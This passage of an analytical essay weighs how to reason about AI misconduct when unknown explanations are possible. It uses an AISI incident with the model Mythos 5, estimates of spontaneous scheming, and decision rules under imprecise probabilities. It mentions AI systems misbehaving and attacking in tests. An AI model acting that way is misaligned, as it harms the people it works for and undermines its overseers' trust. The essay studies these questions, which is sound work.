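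The optimist and the neutral physicist agree on the priors for supersymmetry and grand unification, so the gap between 0.82 and 0.69 comes entirely from how probable they consider other explanations. The pessimist also has lower priors for the two theories. Running the model with the neutral physicist's priors for the theories and the pessimist's priors for the other explanations gives 0.49 before the LHC. If the neutral physicist raised the priors of the three main unknown explanations to 0.2 each, the result would be below 0.2.

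The result depends heavily on numbers that Dawid and Wells chose to reflect a general impression of how well physics theories have done. They say they aimed to show how reasonable attitudes lead to different conclusions, rather than to recommend particular values. Particle physics at least has a long record on which to base such an impression.

We can try the same method on AISI's July 2026 incident. Suppose an unknown feature of the test might have made the incident certain whether H or R was true. If we give this feature a prior of 0.025, the likelihood ratio of H to R falls only from 5 to 4.2, because the incident already had a fairly high probability, 0.1, under R. With a prior of 0.2, the ratio falls to 2.1. We have no established success rate for theories of AI behaviour to help us choose between these priors.

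### Unknown chemistry on other planets

Astronomers searching for life also have to allow for unknown explanations. Suppose a telescope detects that a planet's atmosphere contains a gas that living things produce on Earth. Astronomers can list ways the gas could form without life. For example, starlight can split water vapour, leaving oxygen behind when the lighter hydrogen escapes into space. But many planets are unlike anything in the solar system, and their chemistry may include processes that nobody has thought of.

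Let the prior probability of life be 0.01, and the probability of the gas 0.5 with life and 0.001 from known non-living causes. The gas then raises the probability of life to 0.83. If there is also a 2.5 percent chance that some unknown process always produces the gas on lifeless planets of this kind, the probability of life is only 0.16. (These figures are again illustrative.)

Astronomers could reduce this uncertainty without identifying the unknown process. If they found the gas on three out of a hundred planets that were too hot for life but otherwise similar, they could estimate how often it occurs without life. To make a similar estimate for AI misconduct, researchers would have to count how often it occurs in systems known to have no conflicting aims. They currently have no reliable way to identify such systems.

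### A wrong number or a missing theory

Forecasts of AI progress have a short record, but it includes some large surprises. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a measure of how well the pretrained model can compress text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

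Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes a fixed fraction of the loss that training can still remove, so the improvements get smaller. A forecast that combined such a law with steady growth in computing power would have been badly wrong about 2026.

But a forecast can fail even when no theory was missing, if the forecaster put the wrong number into the right theory. Dawid and colleagues count theories that differ only in a parameter's value as one theory, since changing a number is much easier than inventing a new mechanism. One can therefore ask whether forecasters could have predicted the result by changing a number in the model they already had.

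One explanation of the faster fall in loss passes this test. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems and applied two years of research all at once, with a large amount of computing power. If so, the scaling laws may have been right, and the mistake was to assume steady growth. gw does not claim to know whether this happened, but treats it as the leading explanation and criticises the analysis by Cotra and colleagues for leaving it out.

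The measurements could also be misleading. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI acknowledged that its sample of code was small. GPT-4o also divides text into pieces differently from GPT-4, and the figures may not correct for this. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact but does not rule it out.

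A better candidate for a missing mechanism comes from the period before the loss began to fall quickly. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. The improvement came mostly from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Someone forecasting capabilities from pretraining loss alone would have missed this improvement, whatever numbers they used.

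Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of capability around the time reasoning models appeared. Separate trends for reasoning and other models fitted those three measures best. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. These results are good evidence that a single trend line left something out. They don't show that nobody had thought of reasoning training, because forecasters may have known about it but underestimated its effect.

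A later acceleration in AI progress shows how quickly a new explanation can weaken an argument, as Rowbottom said it could. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, and many people attributed this to AI agents helping with the company's research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of forum notes begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when agents were not yet good enough to be the cause. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be the result of reasoning training, which had sped up OpenAI's models a year earlier. If both explanations predict a doubling equally well, the doubling is not evidence for one over the other.

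The distinction between a wrong number and a missing theory is not always clear. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* describes a dispute over whether modern humans evolved in Africa and spread from there or evolved in several regions. As genetic data accumulated, researchers moved to a range of theories about how much different populations had interbred. They had already named both ends of the range but had not seriously explored the middle. AI misconduct could likewise turn out to be caused partly by repairable faults and partly by conflicting aims.

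These surprises all concern how fast AI systems improve, whereas H, R and C concern why they misbehave. They are a good reason to distrust narrow forecasts of capability, but only weak evidence about the size of C. Pretraining loss is especially weak evidence because, as Kaplan notes, it does not depend on the later training that teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. AISI's surprise at the July 2026 incident is more relevant, but AISI may have misjudged how much misconduct to expect rather than what kind.

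### How thorough the search has been

The no-alternatives theorem applies only when a search has found no alternatives, but the search for alternatives to H and R has already found one, the theory of a constant task-finishing bias. If failing to find a rival would have raised the probability of a theory, finding one must lower it. In the numerical example above, without the allowance for difficulty, finding a rival would reduce the probability that the theory is adequate from 0.55 to 0.20, because it would prove that there were many rivals.

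One could add the new explanation to the list and apply the theorem to the whole list, asking whether anyone has found another theory that fits the evidence equally well. But people have not searched for long, since the detailed analyses of the incident appeared only in October 2026. If a search is so brief that it would fail with probability 0.95 even if there were many rivals, its failure raises the probability in the same example only from 0.55 to 0.56.

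The problem is also hard for reasons unrelated to the number of rival explanations. AISI's researchers had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, and outsiders know even less. If nobody finds another explanation, this lack of information may well be why. The search may also be narrow if, as DiGiovanni suggested, people mostly think of possibilities that come up in their own reading and conversations.

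According to Ruhmkorff, we would have better evidence of completeness if theories stayed stable for a long time while people tried vigorously to replace them, and if theories from different fields supported one another. We would also need reasons to think that someone would have found a missing theory, such as funding for unpopular approaches. Research on AI misconduct has some vigorous disagreement but no long-term stability, and the systems it studies change every few months.

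This kind of evidence may take generations to accumulate. Ruhmkorff tentatively argues that in the meantime people may reasonably be more or less optimistic about whether the true theory is already on the list. For H, that allows a wide range of probabilities for C, though a value near zero is hard to defend while researchers are still adding plausible explanations to the list.

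## Deciding without a settled probability

Deciding whether to take a precaution often requires knowing only whether the probability of H is above or below some threshold, not its exact value. The threshold depends on how burdensome the precaution is and how much harm it could prevent.

### A cheap precaution and an expensive one

With priors of 0.2 for H, 0.6 for R and 0.2 for the catch-all, the probability of H after the July 2026 incident is between 0.28 and 0.63, depending on x. Suppose a developer will lose 100 if H is true and nothing otherwise, but can prevent the loss with a precaution such as delaying a release. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 100 times the probability of H, or between 28 and 63. If the precaution costs 10, it is worth taking whatever x is, so the developer doesn't need to resolve the dispute about the catch-all.

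If the precaution costs 40, it is worth taking only if the probability of H is above 0.4. Setting the posterior equal to 0.4 gives

0.1 / (0.16 + 0.2x) = 0.4

and so x = 0.45. The precaution is worth its cost if x is below 0.45 and a waste if x is above it. Two developers who agree on the priors, the costs and everything about H and R can therefore reach opposite decisions, because they disagree about how probable the incident would be under theories that nobody has stated.

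The odds of 5:3 for H over R don't settle either case. The odds were also 5:3 when the catch-all had a prior of 0.92, but the probability of H was then only 0.02. The expected loss would be 2, too low to justify even the cheap precaution. The odds do limit the probability of H to at most 5/8, because H and R together can't have a probability above one, so a precaution that costs more than 62.5 is never worthwhile. But they set no lower limit above zero, so they can't justify any precaution that costs something.

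The example assumes that only H leads to the loss. If unlisted theories can also lead to it, the developer needs the overall probability of the loss, and the earlier figures for the risk of catastrophe ranged from 0.14 to 0.70. A precaution that prevented the loss regardless of which theory was true would still be worth taking at a cost of 10. At a cost of 40, the decision would still depend on the catch-all.

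### Two rules for a range

A developer who refuses to pick a value for x needs a rule that works with the whole range. One cautious rule is to find each option's lowest expected value in the range and choose the option for which that value is highest. Another, which philosophers call maximality, is to exclude an option only if some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range, and to permit the rest.

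| Cost of precaution | Expected value with it | Expected value without it | Best worst case | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | −63 to −28 | Take it | Take it |
| 40 | −40 | −63 to −28 | Take it | Either is permissible |

The main objection to the first rule is that it is too pessimistic. It would have the developer pay 62 for the precaution, which saves half a unit if x is 0 and wastes 34 at the other end of the range. The rule uses x = 0 because doing nothing looks worst there, but setting x to 0 gives the same posterior as leaving the catch-all off the list. Oddly, then, a developer who adopts the rule because x is unknown makes the same choice as someone who has never heard of the catch-all. If the developer stood to gain 100 from H instead of losing it, the rule would use x = 1.

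Maximality avoids this, but it lets a single admissible probability block a conclusion that all the others support. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (Vinding, 2026) describes a hypothetical action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing a lifetime of it for a whole group, depending on which admissible probability is used. Maximality permits doing nothing, because the action is slightly worse than doing nothing at one end of the range. A tiny piece of new evidence could remove that end and make the action compulsory. In the developer's case, the precaution is compulsory at a cost of 27 and optional at 28.

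One reader defended maximality in the comments on Vinding's essay. The reader argued that if every probability in the set is just one acceptable way to represent the same evidence, then any disagreement among them, large or small, means that the evidence favours neither option. Vinding replied that the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable probabilities is vague, so a slight shift in the boundary should not completely change the verdict.

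Vinding allowed one option to be better than another to a degree. As a simple illustration, he calculated the degree by dividing the midpoint of an action's range of net benefits by half the width of the range. The precaution costing 40 has a net benefit between −12.2 and 22.5, so it is better than doing nothing to degree 0.30. But the midpoint depends on which quantity we take the middle of. If we take the middle of the range of probabilities for H, we get 0.45, which favours the precaution. If we instead take the middle of the range of x, which is 0.5, the probability of H is 0.38, which counts against it. This is the same difficulty as in Bertrand's paradox, and Vinding did not claim that the midpoint was the only reasonable choice.

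### When the argument behind an estimate is flawed

Experts sometimes put the risk of a disaster so low that no precaution seems worthwhile. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such an estimate is only the probability of the disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let D be the disaster and S the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(D) = P(S) × P(D|S) + P(not-S) × P(D|not-S)

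In their example, a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flawed argument therefore adds a risk of one in a million, which is nearly all of the total risk and about a thousand times the report's figure.

This is the problem of the likelihood on the catch-all in another form. Not-S covers every way the argument could fail, including ways that nobody has identified, so P(D|not-S) is as hard to estimate as x. P(D|not-S) matters so much here for the same reason as x did in Fitelson and Thomason's urn, where the named theories contributed very little. We also know more about how often arguments fail than about what happens when they do. For example, Ord and colleagues cited a statistical model suggesting that journals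 would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. That rate helps us estimate P(not-S), but not P(D|not-S).

Some flaws are plain mistakes, and others come from missing theories. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from its temperature and the way it conducts heat. He could not have allowed for the heat from radioactive decay, because nobody had discovered it yet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb was about two to four times as powerful as they had predicted.

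Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might destroy the Earth. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, in a world of 6.5 billion people, the second term must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they knew of no argument that it was that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who worked on the safety analysis spoke of a probability below 10^-40. If the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw were each only one in a billion, the risk would still be 10^-18.

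Critics worried that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Scientists can also reduce the second term by adding independent arguments. In the collider's safety analysis, they argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate, that stable ones would probably not be of the dangerous kind, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

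A small chance that an argument is flawed hardly matters for a moderate estimate, and might change 10 percent to 10.001 percent. Arguments about AI are much more likely to be flawed. If an argument puts the risk at 0.1 and has an even chance of being flawed, the total risk is 0.05 + 0.5 × P(D|not-S), where P(D|not-S) is the risk if the argument is flawed. The total can be anything from 0.05 to 0.55. Even the lower limit can be enough for a decision, since a 0.05 risk of losing 100 justifies paying up to 5 to prevent the loss.

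Very low estimates are more sensitive to the chance that the reasoning behind them is wrong. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Suppose the probability is 0.1 percent if their reasons are sound and 5 percent if they are not, and that there is a 10 percent chance they are not. The total is then about 0.6 percent, most of it from the case where their reasons are unsound.

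### Whether governments should use the numbers

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction from AI. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones because they have a physical model, and nobody has a comparable model of AI. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In a tournament held in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, even though participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate among expert forecasters was 0.38 percent.

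A good record on other questions does not show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the accurate one would score better. Someone who gives one-in-a-million dangers a probability of 1 percent could therefore have an excellent record.

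They added that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. In the running example, these two quantities are the probability of the catch-all and P(D|C). Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development.

This standard is stricter than maximality. The precaution costing 10 is worth taking at every probability from 0.28 to 0.63, but it fails the standard unless it has some other benefit, because it wastes 10 if the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the range depends on priors and likelihoods that nobody can justify. If the probability of H can be anything from 0 to 0.63, maximality permits the developer to take the precaution or refuse it, while their standard still rules the precaution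 out.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that refusing a precaution is also a choice, and that it is the better one only if the risk is low enough. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When doing nothing is just one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough and disputed probabilities. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly objected that its claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is itself an uncertain estimate. The reader added that a policy that has to work if the risk is negligible should also have to work if it is high.

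Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two cases differently because they believe a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The burden of proof, in their view, therefore falls on those who want restrictions. The reply about inaction does not answer this, because a government can make a serious mistake by doing nothing without misusing its power. But the argument has little force against a company deciding whether to delay its own product, and they accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers.

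In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024) of the forecasting platform Metaculus defended the use of probabilities in policy. Hickman argued that they make forecasters accountable, since others can check who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI progress, but doubt that skill at those forecasts carries over to predicting extinction. A record of accurate forecasts about progress cannot settle whether it does.

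A more recent proposal uses more than one number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, described a six-sided die of which we have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. The evidence directly supports a star to the extent of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only the two blank faces are ruled out, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone forced to give a single probability might say 1/3, the proportion of stars among the visible faces. The three unseen faces resemble the catch-all, except that we know how many there are.

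A probability of 0.25 for an AI catastrophe can therefore describe very different states of knowledge. One expert might think the evidence supports catastrophe to degree 0.25 and its absence to degree 0.75. Another might assign 0.001 to catastrophe, 0.003 to its absence, and the remaining 0.996 to ignorance. Policymakers can tell these experts apart if they also ask how strong the evidence is on each side, as Lohn recommends, but they still need a way to decide. If they treat the second expert's Belief and Plausibility as the ends of a range, which Lohn warns is not always appropriate, the range runs from 0.001 to 0.997 and maximality permits almost any option.

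### Consequences that nobody has thought of

The precaution in the example has known effects: it costs a fixed amount and prevents the loss. Real precautions also have consequences that nobody has foreseen, and DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that these undermine comparisons between actions. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restated the argument for people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. It has three premises:

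- To prefer one action to another on these grounds, we must have reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
- If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no reason to expect this of either action.
- Our understanding of the total consequences of any action is that coarse.

It follows that concern for everyone's good never justifies preferring one action to another.

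The developer's precaution had a net benefit between 18 and 53 at a cost of 10. If its unforeseen effects could be worth anything from −60 to 60, the net benefit is between −42 and 113, and maximality no longer requires the precaution even at that low cost. We can't assume that unforeseen benefits and harms cancel out because, as DiGiovanni points out, each newly discovered consequence should change our view of those still undiscovered, so the two no longer balance.

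The reply that inaction is also a choice applies here too, but DiGiovanni answers that having to choose does not show that we have an impartial reason for choosing one option over the other. Still, DiGiovanni's argument supports doing nothing no more than it supports acting. In *A case for ignoring unawareness*, Crisford (2026) considered the practical response that we may as well assume the argument is wrong, because if it is right we have no good reason to choose anything. DiGiovanni answers that other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, would remain and might favor a different choice.

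Other critics target the third premise. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that DiGiovanni needs the claim that nobody could ever form a reasonable judgement on the question, which is much stronger than the claim that the question is very hard. West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats unawareness as a lack of time to work out what known facts imply, and argues that on this view we can estimate and limit it. This could help with consequences we have overlooked, but it seems less useful for those that depend on facts nobody knows, as Kelvin's error did.

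In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported in *Results* that it attracted 76 essays and that the three judges, including DiGiovanni, had not significantly changed their minds. In the first-prize essay, Elliott Thornley accepted ranges of probabilities but denied that they leave every choice open.

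The running range illustrates Thornley's idea. Suppose a developer can fund research on conflicting aims, worth 100 if H is true and nothing otherwise, or research on other causes of misconduct, worth 100 if H is false and nothing otherwise. A third option is an audit worth 40 either way. The first project has an expected value between 28 and 63 and the second between 37 and 72, so neither beats the audit at every probability in the range. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the two projects has an expected value of 50 whatever the probability of H, so even someone who follows maximality has to reject the audit.

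Thornley concluded that we should avoid options that are not best at any admissible probability, and choose one that is uniquely best at some probability. Jesse Clifton, another judge, found the argument neat but thought that being best at one probability was very weak support for an option, since the same option can be terrible at another.

Using the approach in Vinding's essay, we would still favour the cheap precaution to degree 0.45 after adding the unforeseen effects. This assumes that those effects could be as good as they could be bad. In the comments on the essay, DiGiovanni saw no reason to think that either end of such a range, from bad to good, was further from zero than the other once all the unforeseen consequences were included. Vinding thought the evidence for the best strategies was clearly stronger than the evidence against them.

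DiGiovanni's conclusion concerns an action's total consequences, so it does not apply to every decision about AI. DiGiovanni accepts that we can compare strategies on a smaller scale if we understand the mechanisms well and have succeeded consistently in similar cases. For example, AISI's replays are good evidence that an explicit instruction makes Mythos 5 much less likely to attack in that situation. A developer who wants to prevent such attacks can act on this evidence without knowing how the instruction will affect the distant future.
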